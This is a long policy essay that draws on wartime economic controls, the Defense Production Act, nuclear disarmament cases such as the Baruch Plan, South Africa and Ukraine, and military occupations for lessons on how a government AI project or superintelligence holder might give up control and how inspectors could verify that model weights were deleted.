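Wilson took over the telephone and telegraph lines on August 1, 1918, under a resolution Congress had passed in July. He put them under Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, who had long wanted the Post Office to own them. Burleson raised long-distance rates, and telephone operators in New England went on strike. Congress ordered him to return the lines at the end of July 1919, but let his rates stand for up to four more months. AT&T did fairly well under government control, because the government guaranteed its dividends and Burleson took the blame for the higher bills.

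### Price control and rationing after 1945

The Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942 let the Office of Price Administration cap most American prices and rents. At its peak the office had roughly 60,000 paid employees and several times as many volunteers. The act was due to expire on June 30, 1946. Polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep price control, but manufacturers and farmers lobbied hard against it, and Congress passed an extension with so many exceptions that President Truman vetoed it.

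Price controls therefore lapsed. Consumer prices rose by about 6% in July, and food prices by about 14%. Congress revived the controls in a weaker form on July 25. Ranchers had rushed cattle to market while prices were uncontrolled, and they held back further cattle when officials restored the limits on meat prices. Butchers ran out of meat shortly before the midterm elections. Truman lifted the controls on meat in October, but his party lost both chambers of Congress on November 5. Four days later he ended nearly all the remaining controls, keeping those on rent, sugar and rice.

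Voters paid higher prices when the controls lapsed, then faced a meat shortage after they returned. The controls might well have lasted longer if Congress had extended the act in June. A government that lets an AI monopoly lapse for a month and then restores it may likewise find that companies have used the gap to make it unworkable.

Britain, by contrast, kept rationing food for nine years after the war. Rationing began in January 1940 under wartime emergency powers. In 1945 Parliament passed a transitional act that kept those powers for five years, and it later extended the act one year at a time. The government even rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, which it had never done during the war. It stopped rationing sweets in April 1949, but people bought so many that it rationed them again in August. The last limits, on meat and bacon, ended on July 4, 1954.

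Shortage, the usual explanation, doesn't fully explain why Britain rationed food until 1954. Britain imported much of its food and had few dollars to pay for it, but West Germany, which had been much hungrier in 1946, ended food rationing in 1950. The Labour government also thought rationing was fair, and the Ministry of Food had signed long contracts as the country's main buyer of imported meat. The Conservatives campaigned against controls and won the 1951 election, but still took almost three years to end rationing.

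### Selling factories that never had a private owner

A factory that the government built itself has no previous owner to return it to, so in 1945 the US government had to find buyers for hundreds of war plants, though it kept the ones that made atomic bombs. The Surplus Property Act of 1944 required officials to discourage monopoly when they sold the plants and to ask the attorney general whether each large sale would break antitrust law.

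This mattered most for aluminum. Until 1941 Alcoa made all of the country's new aluminum, and during the war it ran nearly all of the government's smelters, so it was the obvious buyer for them. But in March 1945 a federal appeals court ruled that Alcoa was an illegal monopoly, and postponed the remedy until the government had disposed of its plants. Stuart Symington, who headed the disposal agency, canceled Alcoa's leases and pressed it to license a patented refining process without charge. In 1946 he turned most of the plants over to Reynolds, a small recent entrant, and Kaiser, a shipbuilder new to the business, for much less than they had cost to build. By about 1950 Alcoa had roughly half of American capacity, Reynolds 31% and Kaiser 18%.

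The sale still left an oligopoly of three producers, but it changed the industry more than years of litigation had. That change depended on access to Alcoa's patents as much as on the plants, because the new producers could not have run a key refinery without Alcoa's process.

The government took much longer to give up synthetic rubber production. It built about 50 plants after Japan captured the main sources of natural rubber, and by 1945 they were making more than 700,000 tons a year, up from almost nothing in 1941. Congress kept the plants for a decade because it feared another war. Under a 1953 law, a commission sold most of them in 1955, largely to the rubber, oil and chemical companies that had been running them. Several big tire makers thus became suppliers to their smaller competitors, some of which protected themselves by buying plants jointly.

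The buyers of an AI project's assets would need its model weights, its training methods and enough computers to use them. Weights can be copied to many buyers, which makes it easier to create competitors than it was with smelters. But each computer can go to only one buyer, and if one company buys most of them, the others will be able to run the model but not improve it. The founders should therefore set a limit on any buyer's share of the computers before the project starts, because by the time of the sale, the company operating the project will look like the only safe choice, as Alcoa did.

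### Does each crisis leave government larger?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows quickly in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not all the way back to where it would have been without the crisis. According to this *ratchet thesis*, programs acquire beneficiaries, courts approve new powers, and people come to accept what once seemed outrageous. Higgs cared more about what government is allowed to do than about how much it spends. The War Industries Board, for example, closed in seven weeks, but in 1933 Hugh Johnson, who had worked with it, headed a New Deal agency that organized whole industries in a similar way.

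In 1961, Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman made a related argument about public spending. In their account, voters resist higher taxes in peacetime but accept them in a war. By the time the war ends, voters are used to paying more, so civilian spending replaces some of the military spending. Peacock and Wiseman called this the *displacement effect*. British public spending fits it well, since it was about 12% of national income before the First World War, 24% in the 1920s and 37% in the mid-1950s.

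A before-and-after comparison exaggerates the effect, however, because spending might have grown anyway. If spending was 10% of national income and already rising by 0.2 points a year, it would have reached 12% ten years later without a war. If it reached 14%, the war explains at most two points of the four-point rise. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its public spending rose from about 10% of national income in 1913 to 31% in 1960.

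Whether the Second World War had a lasting effect on the size of the US federal government depends on the measure. Federal spending was about 10% of national output in 1940, more than 40% in 1944 and only about 11% in 1948, so on this measure the war had almost no lasting effect. The Korean War and the long rivalry with the Soviet Union took spending to around 20% in 1953. But federal civilian employment rose from about 1 million in 1940 to 3.8 million in 1945, and was still about 2 million in 1948. The political scientists Karen Rasler and William Thompson studied long runs of spending and tax data from several major powers, and reported in 1985 that the largest wars had lasting effects while smaller ones mostly did not.

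The evidence therefore supports a ratchet after some very large crises, but not after every crisis. Higgs's version is harder to test because nobody can count powers the way economists count dollars. It is also more worrying for AI, because a project could cut its budget and most of its staff while keeping its most important power.

### What stayed

The controls that survived were mostly cheap for the government to run. In 1915, after rent strikes in Glasgow, Parliament froze many British rents until six months after the war. Landlords could not freely set the rent on most new private tenancies until January 1989. American rent control outlasted the other price controls. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1948, and New York took over its part of the system in 1950 and still applies it to some apartments. Ending rent control hurts people who know exactly how much more they will pay, while many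 of the people it would help don't know they would benefit.

Income-tax withholding has proved even more durable. From July 1943, American employers had to deduct tax from each paycheck, because the war had expanded the income tax from about 4 million people to more than 40 million. Withholding had no expiry date. It also brings in money, employers do most of the work, and workers hardly notice the tax because it is deducted before they are paid.

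Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 for the Korean War. The act had an expiry date, but Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In 1953 Congress dropped four of the act's seven titles, which had let the government requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and restrict loans, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The surviving titles let the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and pay companies to expand production.

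This history counts both for and against Higgs. The powers that hurt voters and owners most lasted three years, and the ones that mainly bring companies contracts and subsidies have lasted 76. Presidents have also used these surviving powers well beyond war, including to keep gas and electricity flowing to California utilities and to speed up deliveries of baby formula, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties stretch the meaning of national defense to subsidize favored industries. The latest beneficiary is a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, as reported in Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

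The Defense Production Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years. The first lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the entire Gulf War, during which the government used other laws to prioritize military orders. This is decent evidence that the country could manage without the act, but Congress revived it anyway. Most of the act's powers lapsed again on September 30, 2025, and Congress restored them in November. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* (2025) describes the debate over the scope of these powers at the time of the second lapse.

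Its latest deadline is December 11, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) put that date into a stopgap funding bill, which passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. President Trump signed the bill on September 2. A member who wanted the act to expire would have had to vote against funding the whole government. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another general extension among the most likely outcomes in December.

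A House bill, approved 41–0 in committee, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would limit the president's priority-order power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit would be weak, since the president can declare national emergencies alone and dozens are already in effect.

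### The Defense Production Act and AI

President Biden used the act in October 2023 to make AI companies share safety-test results with the government, and Trump repealed that order when he returned to office in 2025. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on military use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A defense official said that if the company did not comply by that Friday, the Pentagon would invoke the act to use Anthropic's models "regardless of if they want to or not" (Copp and Duncan, in *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*).

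Lawyers doubted that the act allowed this. Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator told AP that no government had ever used it to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. The power to requisition property, which would have fitted the threat better, had expired in 1953.

The Pentagon does not seem to have carried out the threat. Trump instead told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic in military contracts (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). So the government had other ways to punish a company that refused. Still, it was able to threaten an AI developer with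 a 75-year-old law written for the Korean War. Whoever drafts emergency powers over AI should expect later officials to find uses for them that nobody now has in mind.

### Why some controls ended sooner

| Control | Time from the end of fighting to the end of the control | What probably mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board | 7 weeks | Borrowed staff, doubtful legal powers |
| Telephones and telegraphs | 9 months | Owners waiting, higher bills |
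| American railways | 16 months | Owners waiting, heavy losses |
| Most American price controls | 15 months | Organized opposition, empty butchers' shops |
| Synthetic rubber plants | 10 years | No previous owner, fear of another war |
| British food rationing | 9 years | Shortage of dollars, belief in fair shares |
| Defense Production Act | Still in force after 73 years | Companies that benefit, little cost to voters |

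These are a handful of cases from two democracies, and most of them have several plausible explanations. The officials who ran the controls also could not have resisted an order to stop. Burleson wanted to keep control of the telephones, and McAdoo wanted to keep control of the railways, but neither had any means of defying Congress.

A state AI project would share some of the conditions that ended wartime controls quickly only if its founders arranged for them. The clearest example is having owners who want their property back. If the government leases the existing companies' computers and models, their shareholders will want them returned and can sue. If it builds its own data centers, there will be no previous owners to reclaim them, as with the rubber program. Buying the companies outright would be worse still, because the former owners would already have their money and would have no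 further claim.

The railway formula would suit AI companies badly, though. Suppose a company earned 10, 30 and 90 in the three years before the seizure. Its guaranteed income would be the average, about 43, which is less than half of what it earned in the final year and far less than it expected to earn. Its owners would fight the seizure in court and might hide what they could. But if the government paid them for all the growth they had expected, they would have little reason to ask for their business back. A rent that started at a fair level and rose steeply after the planned end date would protect the owners from ruin and make delay expensive for the government.

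The returned property also has to be useful. A locomotive from 1917 still pulled trains in 1920, but an AI model can be obsolete within a year. If the government promised only to return what it took, the companies would get outdated models. They therefore need a right to the project's current models, or at least to enough computers and know-how to catch up. If current models are too dangerous to release, the companies could get older ones, along with a licensing system that lets them continue development under inspection.

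Voters noticed meat shortages and higher telephone bills, but they might not notice an AI monopoly, because it would mainly deprive them of products that nobody had been allowed to build. They would notice losing a product they already used. According to the company, the June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off hundreds of millions of people, which may be one reason the order was so short-lived. A project that gave everyone a free and capable assistant would probably be popular for years.

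Staff on loan would help, as they did in 1918. The Defense Production Act already lets the government keep a reserve of industry executives it can call up. An AI project could borrow engineers from several companies and guarantee their old jobs, so that ending the project would not put them out of work. Borrowed staff may favor their employers while they serve and will take knowledge back with them, though some of that knowledge transfer is useful if the aim is to restore competition. The arrangement fails if the project has absorbed the companies, or if AI does most of the work and there are few people to send back.

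The railways lost money every month, which gave Congress a reason to return them. An AI project that sold its services could, like income-tax withholding, bring in more than it cost, and ending it would then force legislators to raise taxes or cut spending to replace its profits. The founders could avoid this by barring the project from selling anything, or by paying its revenue directly to the public and continuing the payments under whatever system replaces it. The second option is riskier, because people who receive money from a monopoly may come to defend it.

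Shortage would be the hardest condition for a project to escape. Advanced chips may stay scarce for years, and the danger that justified the project may never go away. Britain had to ration sweets again four months after it stopped, because demand surged, and a first attempt to release chips could fail the same way. Releasing them in batches would be safer, starting with chips for running existing models and holding back those for training new ones until inspectors were in place.

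## Giving up nuclear weapons and nuclear monopolies

When the United States sold off its war plants after 1945, it kept the ones that made atomic bombs. No other country had the bomb for four years, and in 1946 the United States offered to give it up. The offer was not accepted, but governments have since surrendered nuclear weapons or loosened nuclear monopolies in several ways. These cases resemble temporary control of AI more than food rationing does, because the power at stake could decide a war.

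### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, who had run the War Industries Board in 1918, presented the American offer to a United Nations commission on June 14, 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. The monopoly would therefore have passed to a new holder rather than ended. Baruch proposed roughly this order:

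1. Governments agree on a charter that fixes the stages, or fixes how to move from one to the next.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium, takes over dangerous plants and sends out inspectors.
3. Governments set punishments for violations, which no great power can veto.
4. The United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and gives the authority all its know-how.

The government study behind the plan, excerpted in Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, suggested that the United States disclose its secrets in at least four stages, starting with what other countries needed to know to judge whether the plan could work.

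Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed the order, banning the bomb first and making its owners destroy their stocks within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the great powers would keep their veto. In 1947 the Soviet government added periodic inspections of declared plants to its proposal, but it never accepted international ownership.

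Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners its uranium mines and stopped its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Washington could then have insisted that controls were not yet "adequate" and never taken the fourth step. Most UN members sided with the United States, so without a veto the Soviet Union would have faced punishment by a hostile majority. Even if the Americans had kept their word, they would still have known how to build a bomb.

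Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its stock of bombs, about nine in mid-1946, and trusted the Soviet Union, a closed dictatorship that was secretly building its own. President Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world couldn't arm against it.

Neither government acted as if it expected the talks to succeed. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July. Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The commission approved the plan 10–0 in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.

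Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime science, predicted that the American and British lead would last at most three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Because the lead was so short, the United States had a reason to bargain early, but Stalin also had a reason to wait.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded from the plan's failure that rivals won't see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A fairer sequence would make both sides give something up at every stage. For example, the United States could have moved a third of its bomb cores to a neutral country when inspectors reached the first Soviet mines. Stalin would probably have refused this too, since he wanted a bomb of his own. But a less determined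 rival might accept an AI project that moved some of its computers abroad each time the rival admitted inspectors.

### The monopoly at home

The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, gave a civilian commission a monopoly inside the United States. The commission owned all the country's fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that could make it. The act also kept information about atomic energy secret unless the commission released it, and even Britain, which had helped build the bomb, lost access.

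The act had no end date. It required the commission to report to the president when a civilian use became practical. Congress then had 90 days to consider the report before the commission could license private companies. The commission therefore decided when to begin loosening its own monopoly.

Pressure to loosen the US government's monopoly on nuclear energy came mostly from outside the government. By 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union were both planning nuclear power stations, and American companies wanted to enter the business. A 1954 act let companies own reactors under license, although the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. A 1964 law let them own the fuel, and required them to do so by 1973. The government went on enriching most of the country's reactor fuel until the 1990s, and it has never given up its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

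This is a good precedent for replacing a monopoly with licensing, since each step left inspectors and permits in place. But it took 18 years, and the government gave up nothing it needed for war. It could separate power stations from bombs because they use different equipment and usually different grades of uranium. An AI project would have more trouble separating civilian from dangerous uses, because the same model might help a hospital with staffing and a general with a coup.

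### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six finished bombs and parts of a seventh. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each bomb contained 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and had a yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, slightly less than or about the same as that of the Hiroshima bomb.

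President F. W. de Klerk took office in September 1989 and agreed in principle that November to dismantle South Africa's nuclear weapons. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee in charge of the dismantling, explains that the weapons had become a liability because the threat from Soviet-backed Cuban troops in Angola had receded. Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, would also help end the country's isolation.

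Many observers suspect that the white government also didn't want a black president to inherit the bombs. De Klerk gave the written order on February 26, 1990, 15 days after he released Nelson Mandela from prison, and Mandela won the presidency in 1994. The timing fits both explanations, and Stumpf had an obvious reason to prefer the more respectable one. If the suspicion is right, people who hold a power may destroy it because they distrust their successors. That is welcome when the power is a bomb, but the head of an AI project with the same distrust might delete the models that the public was supposed to receive.

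South Africa melted down the uranium, returned the last of it to civilian stores on the night of September 5–6, 1991, and accepted international inspection on September 16 without mentioning the bombs. De Klerk revealed them to parliament on March 24, 1993. He had ordered officials to destroy the program's documents a week earlier, and they had destroyed most of them by the day before he spoke.

### How inspectors checked the uranium

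The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to find out whether South Africa had declared all its weapons uranium. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small amount rich in uranium-235, the kind that bombs need, and a much larger amount of leftovers. All the uranium-235 that goes in must come out somewhere:

$$x_F F = x_H H + x_L L + x_T T$$

F is the weight of natural uranium fed in, H the highly enriched product, L the low-enriched product and T the leftovers. Each x is the share of uranium-235 in the corresponding material. If the declared products and leftovers contain less uranium-235 than the feed did, somebody may have hidden the rest.

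South Africa had carefully measured the enriched uranium it produced, but not the depleted uranium left over, which it considered nearly worthless. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) puts the leftover material at 370,643 kilograms, with a uranium-235 content of 0.456%, give or take 0.071 percentage points. On that much material, the margin of error amounts to 263 kilograms of uranium-235. Doubling it, as statisticians usually do to cover about 95% of cases, gives 526 kilograms, enough for about ten of South Africa's bombs.

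The inspectors therefore needed the plant's history. Countries have to keep such records for only five years, but the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s and had "fortunately" survived. The inspectors compared production with electricity use, shutdowns and transfers between buildings. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory, inspectors recall reconstructing 15 years of operations on hand calculators. Forensic laboratories in several countries dated samples of ink from the records. One inspector said he never doubted the records, because he came to recognize the habits of the people who had written them.

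South African officials said that the actual gap was less than a fifth of 526 kilograms. Cochran put it at 88 to 105 kilograms, enough for about two bombs. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) gives no final figure but reports that further checks had reduced the gap substantially. After 22 missions, the agency's inspectors thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount matched what the plant could have made.

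Some doubt remains. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went to the weapons program, and the IAEA had not yet resolved a similar gap at a second plant, which made reactor fuel. The inspectors matched serial numbers on the surviving bomb parts to logbooks, then took truckloads of the program's remaining papers into the desert and burned them. Their team leader admitted that there might be copies. Checking that South Africa had destroyed its designs also gave the inspectors some of the information in them. The team leader's own notes went into a safe at the IAEA and passed from one director general to the next, and he later had no idea what had become of them.

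South Africa also kept the uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) estimates that it still had 700 to 750 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 2014, including 220 to 250 kilograms that was unused and close to weapons grade, enough for four or five bombs of the old design. According to Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says* (2024), the energy minister confirmed that the country still has a stockpile, which it has declared to the IAEA. Inspectors can therefore be fairly confident that South Africa has no bombs, but they can't rule out that it could build one again.

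### The warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and fewer than 100 in Belarus, along with thousands of shorter-range ones. Ukraine claimed ownership of its warheads, but Moscow had the launch codes and commanded the units that guarded the warheads in all three countries. Ukraine had missile engineers and might have gained control of some of the weapons within a year or two, but Russia could have attacked first. Ukraine was in a similar position to a country that hosts an AI data center but has no key to the encrypted weights.

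In January 1994 Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would ship at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, and that Russia would send fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations over the same period. Either side could stop if the other did. The exchange worked. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

Ukraine also wanted security. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 5, 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult one another if questions arose about their promises. Kazakhstan and Belarus received similar documents. None of the three powers promised to defend Ukraine, and Russia could veto Security Council action.

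Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and refused to join the consultations that Ukraine requested. It invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine had received reactor fuel in stages as it gave up its warheads, but the promise to respect its borders had to hold permanently. After the last warheads left in 1996, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold if Russia broke that promise.

Bill Clinton, the American president who had pressed Ukraine to disarm, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about it. North Korea had already concluded that disarming was dangerous from the example of Libya, which gave up its nuclear program in 2003 and whose ruler fell to NATO-backed rebels in 2011. Ukraine may have given up less than Clinton's regret implies, because it would have had to pay for warheads it couldn't fire while other countries cut it off. But leaders who consider disarming now will think of Russia's invasion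 before they think of Ukraine's lack of launch codes, and the head of an AI project who is offered safety in return for stepping down probably will too.

Kazakhstan also had bomb material outside the warheads. In November 1994 American aircraft flew out about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that the Soviet navy's fuel program had left at a Kazakh factory. Kazakhstan had told the Americans about it. An honest holder can still overlook dangerous material, so a search is worthwhile even when nobody suspects cheating.

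### Cuts without a treaty and a treaty without a date

After hardliners briefly seized power in Moscow in August 1991, American officials feared for the safety of thousands of small Soviet nuclear weapons. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would not wait for an agreement before withdrawing all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and taking others off ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later.

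Bush could go first because the United States no longer had much use for nuclear artillery shells in Germany and would have lost little if Gorbachev had done nothing. The method was fast, but it had no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its share. An AI project could start a similar exchange of concessions with its rivals by giving up something it hardly needs, but this would be poor evidence that it would give up its best model.

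The five official nuclear powers have also made a much larger promise. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits its members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and doesn't appoint anyone to judge compliance, whereas countries without the bomb had to accept inspections soon after joining. At first those countries had some leverage, because the treaty was due to run for only 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to make it permanent, in return for regular reviews and further promises.

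The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to 12,241 in January 2025, a figure from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The end of the Cold War probably explains most of this fall.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that it had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers. Verification had already broken down in 2023, when Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Russia offered to observe the warhead limits for another year and says it got no answer. In late October there was still no successor treaty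 (An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí hạt nhân* (2026)). Because New START's expiry removed a restraint, while a sunset clause removes an emergency power, an AI agreement that combines both should make the restraints last longer than the powers.

The treaty's members met from late April to May 22 to review it, and failed to agree for the third time in a row. They last adopted a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions and Iran refused it (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that regional disputes also prevented agreement in 2015 and 2022, and argues that review conferences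 shouldn't focus on such disputes. Negotiators had already dropped a direct call for American and Russian talks on replacing New START. Since a final document needs every member's consent, any nuclear power can block one that criticizes it, and any other country can block one over an unrelated dispute.

### Proving that nobody has kept a copy

If an AI project had to delete its most dangerous model when its term ended, inspectors would face the same question as in South Africa, but with much less to measure. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

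| | Weapons uranium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Making more | Years of enrichment | 27 minutes to copy two terabytes over a 10-gigabit connection |
| Evidence of past production | Waste, electricity bills, plant logs | Computer logs, which the holder may control |
| Sign of a hidden stock | The uranium balance may not close | None, because the original is unchanged |
| What use requires | A bomb and a way to deliver it | Enough AI chips |

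*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) similarly contrasts atomic bombs, which are expensive to build and difficult to hide, with weaponized AI, which is likely to be neither. It also finds no political will to create an AI agency as elaborate as the IAEA.

A clean inspection is therefore much weaker evidence about weights than about uranium. Suppose outsiders initially see a 20% chance that the holder has hidden something. If a uranium audit would catch enough hidden uranium for a bomb 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If interviews and rewards for whistleblowers would expose a hidden copy of the weights half the time, finding nothing lowers it only to about 11%.

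AI verification researchers mostly look for ways to check what people do with models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 methods in six layers, including sensors that measure how hard a chip is working. These methods cover large-scale development and deployment. They could show that a big data center was not running a forbidden model, but not that nobody had a copy of the model's file at home.

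*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that inspectors can monitor every use of a model only if they know about every copy. It says whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work and can help verify many kinds of claim. It also suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complex claims without revealing secrets, although this would require favorable advances in AI.

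Whistleblowers are useful only if enough people know about a hidden copy. If each person who knows has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is 27% with three people and 96% with thirty. A holder whose AI does its engineering could probably limit the number who know to one or two. South Africa needed hundreds of people to build its bombs, yet the public got no confirmation until the president announced them.

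Making a secret copy hard to use would be more realistic. Running a model for millions of people, or training a better one from it, takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can count chips and look for large power supplies. But *The Open-Weight Paradox*, discussed earlier, predicts that much of the world's computing power will stay outside any controls for years, and a few dozen unregistered chips might be enough to plan a cyberattack. Counting chips therefore protects better against a holder who wants to dominate the economy than against one who wants a weapon.

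Preventing hidden copies has to begin while the model is in training. The project could limit how fast data leaves its data centers. At one megabyte a second, sending out two terabytes would take 23 days, long enough for inspectors to notice, though an employee could still carry a drive out. South Africa's old records survived by luck, and nobody will be able to work out from an AI project's electricity bills which copies it made, so inspectors should keep their own records of every copy from the first day.

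The inspectors in South Africa considered an item destroyed if rebuilding it would be no faster or cheaper than designing a new one. An AI project that deleted its weights but kept its training data, code and notes would fail that test, because it could train a similar model far more cheaply than a newcomer could. The recipients could ask it to delete those as well, but its engineers would still remember what worked. If the recipients can't rule out a hidden copy, they should insist on getting a model at least as good as the project's before the handover, so that keeping a copy would give the project no lead over them.

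## Returning authority after occupation or interim rule

Giving up authority means handing it to someone else, whereas a government can give up a bomb by destroying it. Foreign armies face this problem when they occupy a defeated country and promise to leave. They decide when to go, they usually influence who takes over, and the people they rule can do little to hurry them. The public could be in much the same position if the holder of a superintelligence promised to give up control.

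### What 24 occupations show

*Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein, 2004) defines an occupation as one state's temporary control of territory over which it claims no permanent sovereignty. Edelstein searched the wars since 1815 and found 24 cases old enough to judge. He left out colonies, annexations, brief interventions, UN missions and wartime conquests such as Germany's control of France. An occupation counted as a success if it protected the occupier's interests in the long run at a reasonable cost. Seven succeeded, four had mixed results and 13 failed.

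In seven cases, the occupier and the occupied population feared the same outside enemy. Six of those occupations succeeded, and the seventh, in South Korea, had mixed results. Of the other 17, only the occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat succeeded. Edelstein argues that a shared threat makes people put up with foreign troops and gives the occupier a reason to keep paying for them. John McCloy, the senior American official in West Germany from 1949 to 1952, recalled that Americans "could do no wrong" in Berlin, where the Soviet threat was closest, but met more criticism elsewhere.

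A believable promise to leave also seemed to help. Seven of the 12 occupiers whose promises had at least some credibility succeeded, and none of the other 12 did. Sharing the work among several countries or getting an international body's approval had a less consistent effect, with four of the nine such occupations succeeding and three failing.

The seven occupations with a shared threat are closer to one observation than to seven, because they all began between 1943 and 1945, arose from the same war and were followed by the Cold War. Chance alone would put six or more of the seven successes among them only about once in 2,900 tries, but that calculation treats all 24 cases as independent. Edelstein also rated each promise's credibility long after most of the occupations had ended, and he accepts that a believable promise can be a result of success as well as a cause.

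His definition of success is a bigger problem for anyone interested in devolution. He counts North Korea as a Soviet success because it stayed in the communist bloc, and Okinawa as an American success even though the United States kept it for 27 years. By his dates, 14 of the 24 occupations lasted ten years or longer.

According to Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein's later book extends the list to 26 cases and finds the same paradox, that success takes a long commitment but a long commitment provokes nationalist resistance. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten found in 2013 that governments installed by foreigners rarely became democratic, and did so most often in rich countries without deep ethnic divisions. Germany and Japan were already industrialized, so the Soviet threat may deserve less credit for their successes than Edelstein gives it. Melissa Willard-Foster gives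 more credit to the Allies' preparations to deter resistance.

Fear of an AI catastrophe might help whoever holds centralized control win consent, as fear of the Soviet Union helped the Americans in Berlin. But that fear wouldn't necessarily make the holder give up control, since the Soviet threat was also a reason for the United States to keep Okinawa.

### Dates and conditions

Edelstein thinks deadlines for withdrawal usually fail. An occupier in firm control faces few consequences for missing one, and if people believe the deadline, the occupier's opponents can wait for it to leave. The NATO-led force that entered Bosnia in December 1995 was supposed to leave after 12 months, which encouraged the former enemies to prepare for another war. Edelstein prefers that occupiers return power gradually in exchange for cooperation, as the Allies did in Italy from 1943, when they gave southern regions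 back to Italian officials as the front moved north.

This is good advice for an occupier that wants to achieve its goals. People who mainly want the occupier to leave have more reason to prefer a departure date.

| Promise | Terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain in Egypt, from 1882 | Nearly 120 pledges by 1907, no date | Agreed in 1954 to withdraw its last troops |
| United States in the Philippines, 1916 | When a stable government exists | Still in control 18 years later |
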